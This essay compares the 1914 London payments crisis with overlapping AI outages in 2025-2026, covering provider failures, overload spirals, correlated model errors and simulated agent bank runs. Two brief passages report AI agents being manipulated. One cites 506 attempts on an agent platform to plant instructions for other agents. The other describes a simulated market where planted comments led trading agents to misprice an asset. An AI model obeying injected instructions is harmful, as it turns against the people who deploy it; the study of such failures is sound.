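Withers, who finished his book in December 1914, considered the crisis over when the moratorium ended. He called the crisis the greatest evidence of London's financial strength that the city could have dreamt of, and he thought the only weakness was in London's customers. No rival had taken London's place. New York had "the chance of a century", because it could have used its gold to lend to everyone who owed London money, but it feared a run on its own banks and kept the gold at home.

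This describes London's power as a creditor well, but it is a strange defence of a payments system. Foreigners used London to pay one another, and for several weeks many of them could not. Withers also could not have known in December that the pound would need support by February.

Roberts, writing a century later, calls the 1914 crisis the City's "gravest-ever" financial crisis because its markets broke down so completely. He counts more than 50 countries and colonies with bank runs and collapsing asset prices. A statistical study by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff lists only 10 countries with a banking crisis in 1914, compared with 8 in 1907 and 20 in 1931, but Roberts considers the 1914 list seriously incomplete.

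The economic historian Anna Schwartz classed 1914 among her "pseudo-crises". She called a crisis "real" only if a scramble for cash threatened a country's money supply. By that definition, her view is defensible for Britain, where the banks reopened on 7 August without a run. But the definition covers only domestic money, and the worst failure in 1914 was in payments between countries.

Roberts thinks people forgot the crisis because the war overshadowed it, no major financial institution failed, and the rescue looked like part of the wartime controls. The small number of failures is weak evidence that the danger was small, since a successful rescue would also have kept failures low. Roberts is more convincing than Withers about how severe the stoppage was, though Withers was right that it did not by itself cause another city to replace London.

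### Breakdown or war

London lost some business directly because of the breakdown. South American exporters who sold to the United States had normally been paid through bills on London. When London refused new bills, some of them drew on New York banks instead, at considerable cost, and Withers expected New York to keep more of this trade afterwards. Such a loss seems likely to last if Brown is right that habit had kept the customers in London, since even a short stoppage can break a habit. He thinks the American economy could almost certainly have provided many of these services long before 1914.

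But part of this change was already under way before the war. Withers thought New York would probably have taken over more of its own trade finance even without a war, because new American banking laws encouraged banks to guarantee bills and open branches abroad. German firms had begun to send money directly instead of going through sterling. Britain's share of the trade of 25 leading countries had fallen from 21.3 per cent in 1890 to 19.9 per cent in the 1900s.

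The war then did much more damage. Brown estimates that Britain's net creditor position shrank by about a quarter between 1914 and 1920. Britain's merchant fleet was a tenth smaller in 1920 than in 1910, while the American fleet had grown by half and the Japanese fleet had more than doubled.

Nobody can calculate how much of the loss came from the stoppage and how much from the war, because no similar stoppage was followed by peace. The order of events suggests that the stoppage was the smaller cause. Nearly every market had reopened within about five months, and most of the permanent losses came later, through war borrowing, gold controls and the Depression. The stoppage probably mattered most by bringing New York's banks foreign business a few years earlier than they would otherwise have won it.

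## How hosted AI services have failed together in 2025 and 2026

The largest AI outages of 2025 and 2026 ended within a day. The first part of the 1914 system to restart, the market for old bills, took two weeks. But everyone in the City in 1914 knew that the threat of war had stopped the markets, whereas customers of several AI services that fail on the same morning often cannot find out whether the failures share a cause.

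### Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026

Three of the most widely used AI services broke down within 80 minutes of one another on Thursday 3 September 2026: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok, which is run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Outages of a single service are common, as Walker (2026) pointed out that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but the three rarely fail at once.

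Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's updates, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of OpenAI's fault. Combined with the companies' other status records, they produce this sequence in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), seven hours ahead of California in September:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
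| 12:37 to 12:56 | One model, Claude Sonnet 5, has errors |
| 13:26 | Anthropic reports errors in several other Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | OpenAI's routing error begins |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 15:25 | Only two Claude models still have errors |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident resolved |
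| 17:07 | Grok's outage ends |

Claude's errors affected its website, the programming tool Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Grok failed on the web, in its mobile apps, on the social network X and through its API in two American regions. OpenAI listed 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex, its programming tool, as affected, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

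OpenAI's list did not include its general API, so a wholesaler whose purchasing agent ran on Claude could probably have switched to an OpenAI model that morning if its developers had prepared for it. ChatGPT users were worse off. At the peak, Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, had more than 35,000 American reports about ChatGPT, compared with roughly 1,400 about Claude and 1,200 about Grok. These numbers depend on how many people use each service as well as how badly it failed.

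Each company gave a short explanation. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, without saying whose infrastructure. SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had suffered an outage, but did not give the cause. OpenAI said a routing error, a fault in how it directs requests to its machines, had cut off some users.

Some reports added Google's Gemini to the list. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, counts Gemini among the outages that the companies had confirmed. Google had confirmed nothing, and its public service history shows no Gemini incident that day. However, *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) cites an Ars Technica report of more Gemini complaints and failed API requests between about 14:45 and 15:15. Those times match OpenAI's routing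 error almost exactly, so ChatGPT's users may have moved to Gemini and slowed it down.

### Whether the Memphis outage reached Claude

SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its computers. It did not name the partners. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Anthropic had not said whether its own trouble was related.

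Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's partners. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* describes a multi-billion-dollar deal, which ITPro first covered in May, for "all of the compute capacity" at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI has a second large site in the area and did not say which one had failed.

The timing also points to Memphis, since Anthropic and SpaceXAI reported their problems four minutes apart. Other details fit less well. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the loss of one data centre need not have affected so many models. Claude Sonnet 5 had failed almost an hour before Grok. Claude also recovered 51 minutes before Grok, although Anthropic may have done this by moving its work to other computers. Anthropic had blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for a different outage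 on 28 August, but this time it did not mention one. A shared cause for Claude and Grok is plausible, but no company had confirmed it by 4 September.

ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect with Memphis, because it began more than an hour later. Some coverage blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, on which all three services supposedly relied, but Notebookcheck found no entry for the relevant region in Azure's incident history. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Ars Technica also checked the status pages of Azure, Amazon Web Services and the network company Cloudflare and found no major incident at the time. A fault that never appeared on a public status page remains possible.

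### How much overlap chance would produce

The companies' own status pages give the most direct figures on how often AI services fail. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July 2026, 19 in August and five in the first three days of September. On 25 July, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported the company's fourth incident in four days.

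These incidents varied widely in length. One on 14 July lasted about 40 minutes, while another on the night of 2 June lasted about two and a quarter hours, according to OpenAI (2026). Most must have been brief or partial, because on 4 September OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had been available for 99.64 per cent of the previous 90 days, equivalent to just under 8 hours of downtime. Anthropic reported 99.4 per cent for Claude's website, equivalent to about 13 hours.

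If the two services failed independently, the time for which both should have been down is

expected joint downtime = 0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes

where 129,600 is the number of minutes in 90 days. On 3 September they were down together for 34 minutes, counting only the period of OpenAI's routing error. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, lined up the companies' status records and got 93 minutes, because OpenAI's incident stayed open after the fix. So one morning produced between 12 and 33 times the joint downtime that independent failures would produce in an average 90-day period.

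This comparison makes a shared cause look more certain than it is, because the 2.8 minutes is a long-run average. Downtime is concentrated in occasional outages, so two independent services will have no joint downtime in most quarters and a lot of it in a few.

Suppose every outage lasted exactly an hour. ChatGPT would then have had about 8 outages in the 90 days and Claude about 13, which makes 104 possible pairs. The outages in a pair overlap if they start within an hour of each other, and the chance of that is 2 hours in 2,160. The expected number of overlaps is therefore

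104 × 2 ÷ 2,160 ≈ 0.1

or one overlap every ten quarters, with an average length of half an hour. An overlap of 34 minutes between ChatGPT and Claude is thus about what two unconnected services would produce every two and a half years. Anyone watching four such services has six pairs to look at, and would see an overlap roughly twice a year.

Both uptime figures are also rather soft. The companies publish them as averages across models and types of customer, and both already include the failures of 3 September. OpenAI's page gave Codex an uptime of 100 per cent, one day after the company had recorded errors in four parts of it. Another reading of the page by date unknown would change the result considerably, since OpenAI has also shown 99.26 per cent for ChatGPT:

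| Services compared | Downtime of each | Expected joint downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude's website | 0.36% and 0.6% | 2.8 minutes |
| The same, with the other ChatGPT figure | 0.74% and 0.6% | 5.8 minutes |
| OpenAI's API and Anthropic's API | 0.06% and 0.5% | 23 seconds |

Failures also cluster in time even when companies share no equipment, because engineers tend to change their systems during working hours, when demand is high too. If both companies' outages happened only in the same 50 hours of each week, the expected joint downtime would rise from 2.8 to about 9.4 minutes.

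The third service makes chance a much worse explanation. If Grok had the same downtime as Claude, which is only a guess, all three would be down together for about one second every 90 days. With hour-long outages, the expected number of triple overlaps in a quarter is

8 × 13 × 13 × 3 × (1 ÷ 2,160)² ≈ 0.0009

which is about one in three centuries. Clustering would make such overlaps more frequent, but hardly frequent enough. There had also been an earlier case. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes simultaneous failures of ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity on a Tuesday morning in June 2024, though Perplexity runs partly on other companies' models and may have failed for that reason.

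It is therefore unlikely that all three services failed independently on 3 September. But one cause need not have hit all three, since a link between Claude and Grok alone would remove most of the coincidence. OpenAI's incident count gives a rough way to check this. It logged 55 incidents in the 62 days of July and August, or 0.89 a day. If Anthropic had unrelated incidents at the same rate, the chance that one would start within four minutes of Grok's failure, before or after, is

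0.89 × 8 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.005

or 1 in 200. Claude and Grok were down together for 166 minutes, and the chance that OpenAI would log some incident during that time is about 1 in 10. Most of OpenAI's incidents were smaller than this one, so 1 in 10 is too generous to chance. Still, the gap between the two results suggests that Claude and Grok probably had a common cause and that ChatGPT may just have failed on the same morning.

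OpenAI's routing had failed several times before September, so another routing error that month does not need an outside explanation. On 14 July, a configuration change sent far too much traffic to a small part of the company's capacity, and OpenAI says its safeguards did not prevent the overload. On 25 July, according to OpenAI, an update introduced routes that did not work with an internal service, which broke logins across ChatGPT, Codex and the API. In another case, OpenAI reports that a routine software release removed a resource that requests needed to reach the right machines, and successful conversation requests fell by about 35 per cent at the worst point.

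The cause made no difference that morning to a customer with accounts at all three companies. It matters for the future because a common shock that was present only 0.026 per cent of the time would cause 34 minutes of joint downtime every 90 days.

### Outages with a known cause

When Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, failed in October 2025, the common cause could be identified without inferring it from timing. Tauschek traces the outage to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several processes finishes first. The fault, in the automatic system that maintained internet addresses for Amazon's DynamoDB database service, left the entry for one American region empty, so software that needed the database could no longer find it.

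Many of Amazon's other services in the region depended on DynamoDB, so the failure spread to the systems that start new virtual machines, distribute traffic and check users' identities, and from there to Amazon's customers. ChatGPT, Snapchat and Slack all had problems. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours, although DynamoDB recovered well before the end.

Tauschek attributes the slow recovery to backlogs and unstable health checks. A health check is an automatic test used to decide whether a machine should receive work. If a working machine wrongly fails the test, the remaining machines have to do more, and some may then fail it too.

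A backlog can keep a system overloaded long after engineers have repaired the original fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service can process 100 jobs a minute and normally receives 80. A three-hour stoppage leaves 14,400 jobs waiting. The service has room for only 20 extra jobs a minute, so it needs 12 hours to catch up. If the senders have resubmitted every waiting job once, it needs 24 hours. If repeated requests push the arrival rate above 100 a minute, the backlog grows until somebody limits the traffic.

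Old bills held up new business in a similar way in August 1914. An operator can discard waiting chat requests, which nobody could do with a bill. But Tauschek points out that a failed request from a long-running agent may lose minutes of work and leave a task partly done, so discarding these requests can create a new problem.

Large systems may also be hard to restart because nobody has had to do it recently. In February 2017, an AWS operator who was removing some servers entered a wrong value and took far more of the company's S3 storage service offline than intended. Recovery took over four hours, partly because Amazon had not fully restarted the affected systems for years. The software for updating AWS's public status page also depended on S3.

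The operators of other systems have also identified single faults that spread to many services:

| Date | First fault | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Google Cloud copied a policy update with blank fields around the world | Many Google APIs and several Cloudflare services | About 3 hours |
| October 2025 | AWS lost the address of a regional database service | Other AWS services, ChatGPT, Slack, Snapchat | More than 14 hours |
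| November 2025 | Cloudflare sent an oversized file throughout its network | Software that processed customers' traffic | Almost 6 hours |
| July 2026 | A provider's maintenance system removed network routes | ChatGPT, Codex, OpenAI's API | 6 hours 42 minutes |

The June 2025 failure is the clearest case of a dependency that customers could not easily see. Cloudflare's main network for delivering web pages kept running, but one of the company's data stores relied on outside storage that failed along with Google Cloud. Several Cloudflare products needed that data store, including Workers AI, which runs AI models for other companies. These products worked poorly or not at all for two hours and 28 minutes. A business that bought services from both Google and Cloudflare could have lost both at once, even though they were separate suppliers.

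Running a service in many places did not protect it from these faults either. Google's faulty update reached the whole world within seconds, and Cloudflare's file, which had doubled in size after a change to database permissions, went to machines throughout its network. Separate data centres protect a service against a fire or a power cut at one of them, but they fail together if they all receive the same bad instruction.

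OpenAI (2026) does not name the provider involved in the July 2026 failure, but it was probably Microsoft, whose Azure history has an incident report for the same day, 23 July. The provider's maintenance system had extended routine work to more network devices than intended, including some that carried traffic into and out of its regions. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region about an hour after the trouble started, and service first recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time.

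Then the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a service with traffic, switched on in more regions and dropped legitimate requests. OpenAI had to get the provider to lift some of these defences and raise its network limits, and the last services recovered at 2:26 p.m. The moratoria of 1914 had similarly held up payments abroad.

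## How a failure could spread between AI providers and agents

Each outage with a known cause spread from a supplier to the companies that depended on it. A failure could also spread between AI companies that share no supplier. Customers of a failed provider may switch to another and overload it, models from different companies may make the same bad decision, and agents may stop dealing with one another when they cannot verify each other's identity. All three have a counterpart in July 1914, but the evidence for them in AI ranges from real outages to pure conjecture.

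### Overload

As stock exchanges closed across Europe in 1914, their sellers moved to London. Customers of a failed AI provider could crowd into the remaining providers in the same way. Suppose three providers carry 50, 30 and 20 units of work, and each can handle 20 per cent more than usual. If the largest fails, the other two have room for 6 and 4 extra units. If the displaced work divides between them in proportion to their size, both are full once 10 of the 50 units, or 20 per cent, have moved, and they fail as well if any more arrives.

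If the smallest provider fails instead, the others have 16 units of spare capacity for only 20 units of work, and the threshold is 80 per cent. In general,

threshold = s × (1 − L) ÷ L

where s is the spare capacity as a fraction of the usual load, and L is the failed provider's share of all the work. For the middle provider the threshold is 47 per cent.

A concentrated market is therefore more fragile at the same level of spare capacity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80 per cent of AI deployments depend on three model providers, so the largest must have at least 27 per cent. If the other providers had 20 per cent spare capacity, its threshold, the share of its load that they could absorb, would be at most 55 per cent.

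Dividing the work in proportion to size is also the most favourable assumption. If everyone tried the 30-unit provider first, it would be full after 12 per cent of the work had moved. If it then failed, the last provider would have room for only 4 of its 36 units.

Repeated requests lower the threshold further. If customers send every request k times on average,

threshold = ((1 + s) ÷ k − 1) × (1 − L) ÷ L

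With 20 per cent spare capacity, the share of work that can move before the other providers fail is:

| Average attempts per request | Largest provider fails | Middle provider fails | Smallest provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 47% | 80% |
| 1.05 | 14% | 33% | 57% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 21% | 36% |
| 1.15 | 4% | 10% | 17% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 1.2 attempts, the surviving providers' own customers use up all the spare capacity, even if no customers switch to them from the failed provider. In practice the number of attempts, k, also rises as a service slows down, so an overload can keep itself going. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as a temporary failure whose effect persists after the original problem has gone.

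In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) overloaded a single Nvidia chip running an open model, and repeated requests kept it overloaded after the surge ended. They sent requests at 60 per cent of the chip's capacity, raised the rate to 270 per cent for 107 seconds, and then returned it to 60 per cent for 12 minutes. Their simulated customers gave up on a request after two minutes and sent it again, up to three times. With four attempts at each request, a load of 60 per cent became 240 per cent. None of the requests that arrived in those 12 minutes got a complete answer, even within 14 minutes. When the customers did not retry, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge.

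Zhang and Wang tried stopping work on a request once the customer had given up, but this did not restore service on the three models they tested. Only 12 to 38 per cent of the later requests got an answer. Repeated requests spent almost the full two minutes in the queue, and typically reached the chip less than half a second before the customer gave up again. Limiting retries to a tenth of first attempts did restore service, but left about half the requests from the surge unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same request also restored service and answered all of those requests, though some late.

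Recovery depended on the size of the surge. After a surge to 150 per cent of capacity, which left a backlog of about 54 seconds, all three models recovered despite the retries. The larger surge left a backlog of about 182 seconds, longer than the customers would wait. If customers waited ten minutes, it would take a backlog of about ten minutes to start the same loop. The experiment used artificial requests and one chip, whereas a large provider can bring in more machines.

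A provider can also protect itself by rejecting excess requests, which the three-provider model leaves out. Existing customers then keep their service, but newcomers may get nothing. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, switched 100 conversations at once to a free version of Google's Gemini that accepted 15 requests a minute. Each rejected conversation retried after exactly two seconds, which could produce 3,000 attempts a minute. The limit never had time to reset, and their own system crashed. Longer and partly random waits fixed the problem, but even an orderly queue would have taken almost seven minutes to clear. Paying customers normally have higher limits. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of such failures, includes this one but cites the same tests, so it adds no independent evidence.

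Pandey and Singh also warn that a switch can succeed without the earlier conversation reaching the new model. When their system forwarded only the customer's last message, the new model recalled a needed fact from earlier in the conversation in none of 750 trials. When it forwarded everything, the model recalled the fact in 744. The design nearly guaranteed the first result, because the new model never received the fact. Pandey and Singh, whose company Metriqual makes switching software, call forwarding only the last message standard, but they also say that rival products resend the identical request, which would normally include the whole conversation.

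AI providers have struggled with sudden demand. Claude's consumer services went down on 2 March 2026 after a week of what Anthropic called "unprecedented demand", according to Carrier Management (2026). Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* links the demand to people leaving ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the US defence department. Customers leaving one provider may therefore have helped to overload another, although they were not leaving because of an outage.

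Most people who reported problems that day could not log in, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026). OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* describes a similar weakness: a surge of interest in a new feature overloaded the company's account services, which blocked logins and at times made ChatGPT itself unavailable. A provider with plenty of spare chips may therefore be unable to take many new customers, because they all have to open accounts first.

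Sudden demand has caused overloads, and researchers have reproduced the retry loop, but nobody has yet shown that one AI provider's outage overloaded another. Complaints about Gemini on 3 September 2026 were consistent with this, but the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had brought down ChatGPT.

### Correlated decisions

London's lenders called in their loans in the same week of 1914 without any agreement, because they had drawn the same conclusion from the same news. AI agents with similar enough models could also act together without communicating.

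Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading situations. The situations differed in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, in recent price movements and in analysts' opinions. Each model answered every situation five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap could explain, and measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

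Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. A pair's average score on a general test and whether the same company made both models together explained 48 or 58 per cent of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the test. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

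This similarity limits what anyone gains by combining models. If N models have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of their average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second part at 0.010, which gives:

| Models combined | Variance if independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
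|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.010 |

Three independent models would remove two-thirds of the variance. The models in the study would remove about a third, and they could not remove much more than half, however many were used.

The finding about companies is weaker than it looks. The seven models come from four companies, and only three of the 21 pairs share a company, too few to detect any but a very large effect. The pairs are also not independent, because one unusual model affects six of them. The remainders include sensible reactions to falling prices or analysts' opinions, which two good traders ought to share, so they are not necessarily mistakes.

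Ross and colleagues then let the models trade in a simulated market over 100 rounds, in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI agents replaced traders that bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents' similar behaviour was useful here because they had accurate information.

In another version, every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Depending on the model, between 42 and 68 per cent of orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested obedience. Each market contained only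 one kind of AI model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture would have been safer.

Much larger samples confirm that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected at random. More accurate models again had more similar errors. Unlike Ross and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more similar errors, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. They compared thousands of pairs, so they could detect an effect that would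 be easy to miss with only three.

They also simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had chosen independently, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. With the real models, about 20 per cent got none.

Models from different providers also tend to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15 per cent compared with using one model. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 53 per cent.

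Voting has the same limitation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Giving weak models an equal vote probably explains some of the gap between the vote and the best model, and a customer would not know in advance which model was best.

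Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyze the extreme case in which many agents all run on one model. Writing in a personal capacity, the two Federal Reserve economists show mathematically that adding agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain floor, because a fault in the model affects all of them. They use only illustrative numbers, so they do not establish how high the floor is. They conclude that lowering it requires less dependence on any single model. If capable models from different companies also make similar mistakes, spreading the work among companies would lower the floor by less than a customer might expect.

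A second provider is therefore more useful as a backup than as a check. It can keep running when the first provider stops if the two have separate data centres, networks and login systems. But even a capable model from another company may be wrong when the first model is, and so fail to catch the error. A wholesaler that wants to catch absurd orders might do better with a fixed spending limit, or a clerk who knows last year's sales, than with a third model.

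Researchers have measured shared errors on test questions but have only simulated the damage such errors might do in a market. The closest real case that Ross and colleagues cite is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off share values. Those programs were much simpler than today's AI models.

### Refusal to deal

The acceptance houses refused new bills in 1914 because they doubted that their clients abroad could pay. An AI agent might refuse business from a sound customer because it could not confirm the customer's identity.

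Suppose the wholesaler's agent places an order with a supplier's agent. The supplier needs to know that the agent belongs to the wholesaler, that the wholesaler has allowed it to spend this much, and that the money will arrive. The companies may rely on outside services for all three checks. An identity service typically issues a digital credential that expires after a set time. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one such system, SPIRE, which checks details such as a program's machine and user account before it issues a credential. An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to its identity, because the agent can respond differently each time it receives the same instruction.

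If the identity service fails, the existing credentials keep working until they expire. Suppose, with invented figures, that each credential lasts an hour and that expiry times are evenly spread. The chance that every agent in a transaction still has a valid credential is

(1 − t ÷ T)ⁿ

where t is the time since the failure, T is the life of a credential and n is the number of agents. After half an hour, half the agents can still prove who they are. But only a quarter of transactions between two agents can go ahead, and about 6 per cent of those that need four. If the supplier confirms every credential with the service that issued it, trade stops immediately.

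A payment service may fail halfway through a transaction, leaving the wholesaler's agent without confirmation of a payment it has sent. If the agent pays again, the supplier may get the money twice, and if it waits, the supplier may not ship.

The agents could carry on without checking, but an agent that accepted unverified messages during an outage would be an easy target. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) cites a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. Refusing unverified messages is therefore sensible for each company, but a wholesaler that cannot buy stock soon has to turn away its own customers.

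Restoring the service could overload it again, because every agent would need a new credential at once. *AgentDID* (2026) warns that many agents working at the same time already put extra load on central identity systems, and argues for an identity system that does not rely on a single provider.

Agents can also fail to cooperate even when every identity check works. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" may mean different things in two companies' systems. Each agent then acts on its own interpretation, and neither receives an error message.

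A general refusal by agents to deal with one another is still a conjecture. Login and identity services have failed, for example in the AWS outage of October 2025, but nobody seems to have documented such a refusal as a result. One reason may be that many agents don't check each other's identity, since current systems generally lack effective ways to do so, according to *AgentDID*. Better identity checks could therefore make a general refusal more likely if all the agents depend on the same few services for them.

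### Experiments on how coordination breaks down

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested whether AI agents keep cooperating when each has a reason to withdraw. In one experiment, fifteen AI depositors could keep their money in a bank or withdraw it in each of twelve rounds. The bank paid withdrawals first from cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so early withdrawals hurt everyone who stayed. In a second experiment, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets would pay out later. The borrower's position resembles that of the Danish bank that could repay its old London bills only by selling new ones.

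Both the bank and the borrower could meet all their debts if enough agents stayed, but the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs and the borrower in 29. In 26 of those 29 runs, the borrower failed before its first assets had paid out. The agents had no instructions to cause trouble and could not communicate. They saw only their own positions and public figures from the previous round.

The results improved when agents could make binding promises. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving, the bank's failure rate fell from 77 to 26 per cent. It fell only to 46 per cent when the bank paid depositors to stay, partly because the promised payments added to its debts. Trials succeeded 82 per cent of the time when agents had committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within the first three rounds, compared with 37 per cent when they had committed 10 per cent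 or less.

Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with computing itself. If several agents share a daily allowance of requests to a model, each has a reason to use it freely, and together they may exhaust it long before it resets. The researchers cite simulations of fisheries and pastures in which AI agents usually depleted a shared resource quickly, although they could have made it last.

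These experiments are poor evidence of how often real systems would fail. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions near the point where cooperation breaks down, and they say their results are not forecasts. But the choice of conditions cannot fully explain the failures, because the bank still survived only 3 of 20 runs when they repeated the bank experiment with four of the models under more favourable conditions.

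The method of recording decisions may also have produced some of the withdrawals. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the program used that probability to choose the action at random. An agent that gave a probability of only 5 per cent in every round would have a 46 per cent chance of withdrawing at least once in twelve rounds. A cautious person who found withdrawal slightly attractive might have stayed.

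Every agent in a run used the same model, so the experiment could not show whether a mix of models would cooperate better. Agents using DeepSeek's model kept the bank open in all five runs but let the borrower fail each time, while agents using four other models lost the bank in every run. Results varied too much between models to support a general claim that AI agents panic, and the experiment had no human group for comparison.

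Comparing a simulation with a real event is one way to answer such objections. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), AI depositors re-enacted the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. About 81 per cent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 35 per cent of insured ones, and the run spread to a second bank, First Republic. The pattern is realistic, but the models' training data may have included accounts of both banks, so the simulation may have reproduced what was already known.

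## Access cut off on purpose by states and companies

After Britain entered the war at 11 p.m. on 4 August 1914, its government deliberately cut Germany off from London. Governments and companies have since cut off access to AI chips and software in similar ways. These cutoffs differ from the halt in London's foreign exchange dealing in July 1914, which no government ordered, and from the AI outages of 2025 and 2026, which nobody intended. Preparations for an outage are not always enough for a deliberate cutoff, because all the suppliers in one country have to obey the same law.

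### A ban that worked in one direction

On 5 August a royal proclamation banned trade with anyone living or doing business in Germany. The proclamation, printed in The London Gazette as *A Proclamation Relating to Trading with the Enemy* (1914), also banned new insurance and financial contracts and kept British ships out of German ports. A week later, as The Gazette records, the government extended the ban to Austria-Hungary.

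The August proclamation did not affect most old debts, because it permitted whatever it did not expressly forbid. A stricter one replaced it on 9 September. According to The London Gazette, it barred anyone in Britain from paying an enemy, or from accepting, paying or selling a bill of exchange on an enemy's behalf. Enemies could still pay British creditors what they had owed since before the war.

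Suppose a merchant in Hamburg owed Kleinworts £3,000 on a bill from July. British law let him pay it, but did not let Kleinworts pay a Hamburg bank that held a £3,000 bill Kleinworts had guaranteed. The exception favoured British creditors, but it helped them less than it appeared to, because the same proclamation banned the trade, payments and loans through which the merchant could have obtained sterling.

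The law defined an enemy by location rather than nationality, so an American trader in Berlin was an enemy and a German trader living in New York was not. The August text let London firms deal with a German bank's branches in any other country. After 9 September they could still deal with its branch in Buenos Aires but not the one in Zurich, presumably because officials had realised that trade could reach Germany through its neighbours.

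Brown writes that money still passed between the two sides, with difficulty, through the neutral countries around Germany. This made the Swiss foreign exchange market extremely important, and Germany took special measures to keep it open.

### The cables

On 5 August a British cable ship, the *Alert*, cut the telegraph cables that connected Germany to the United States, according to *CS Alert* (Ashdown, 2021). Some accounts name a different ship, the *Telconia*. Of about 268,000 miles of submarine cable listed in *Threatened Cables*, a newspaper report of 11 August, Britain owned 160,000 miles and Germany 10,000, or less than 4 per cent.

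According to the newspaper, Britain therefore had much more to lose from attacks on cables. But Britain had more routes left when one failed, and its navy could protect the repairs. Roads to the Great War (2026), reviewing a history of wartime communications, says Britain quickly repaired the damage from German attacks and remained the hub of the international network.

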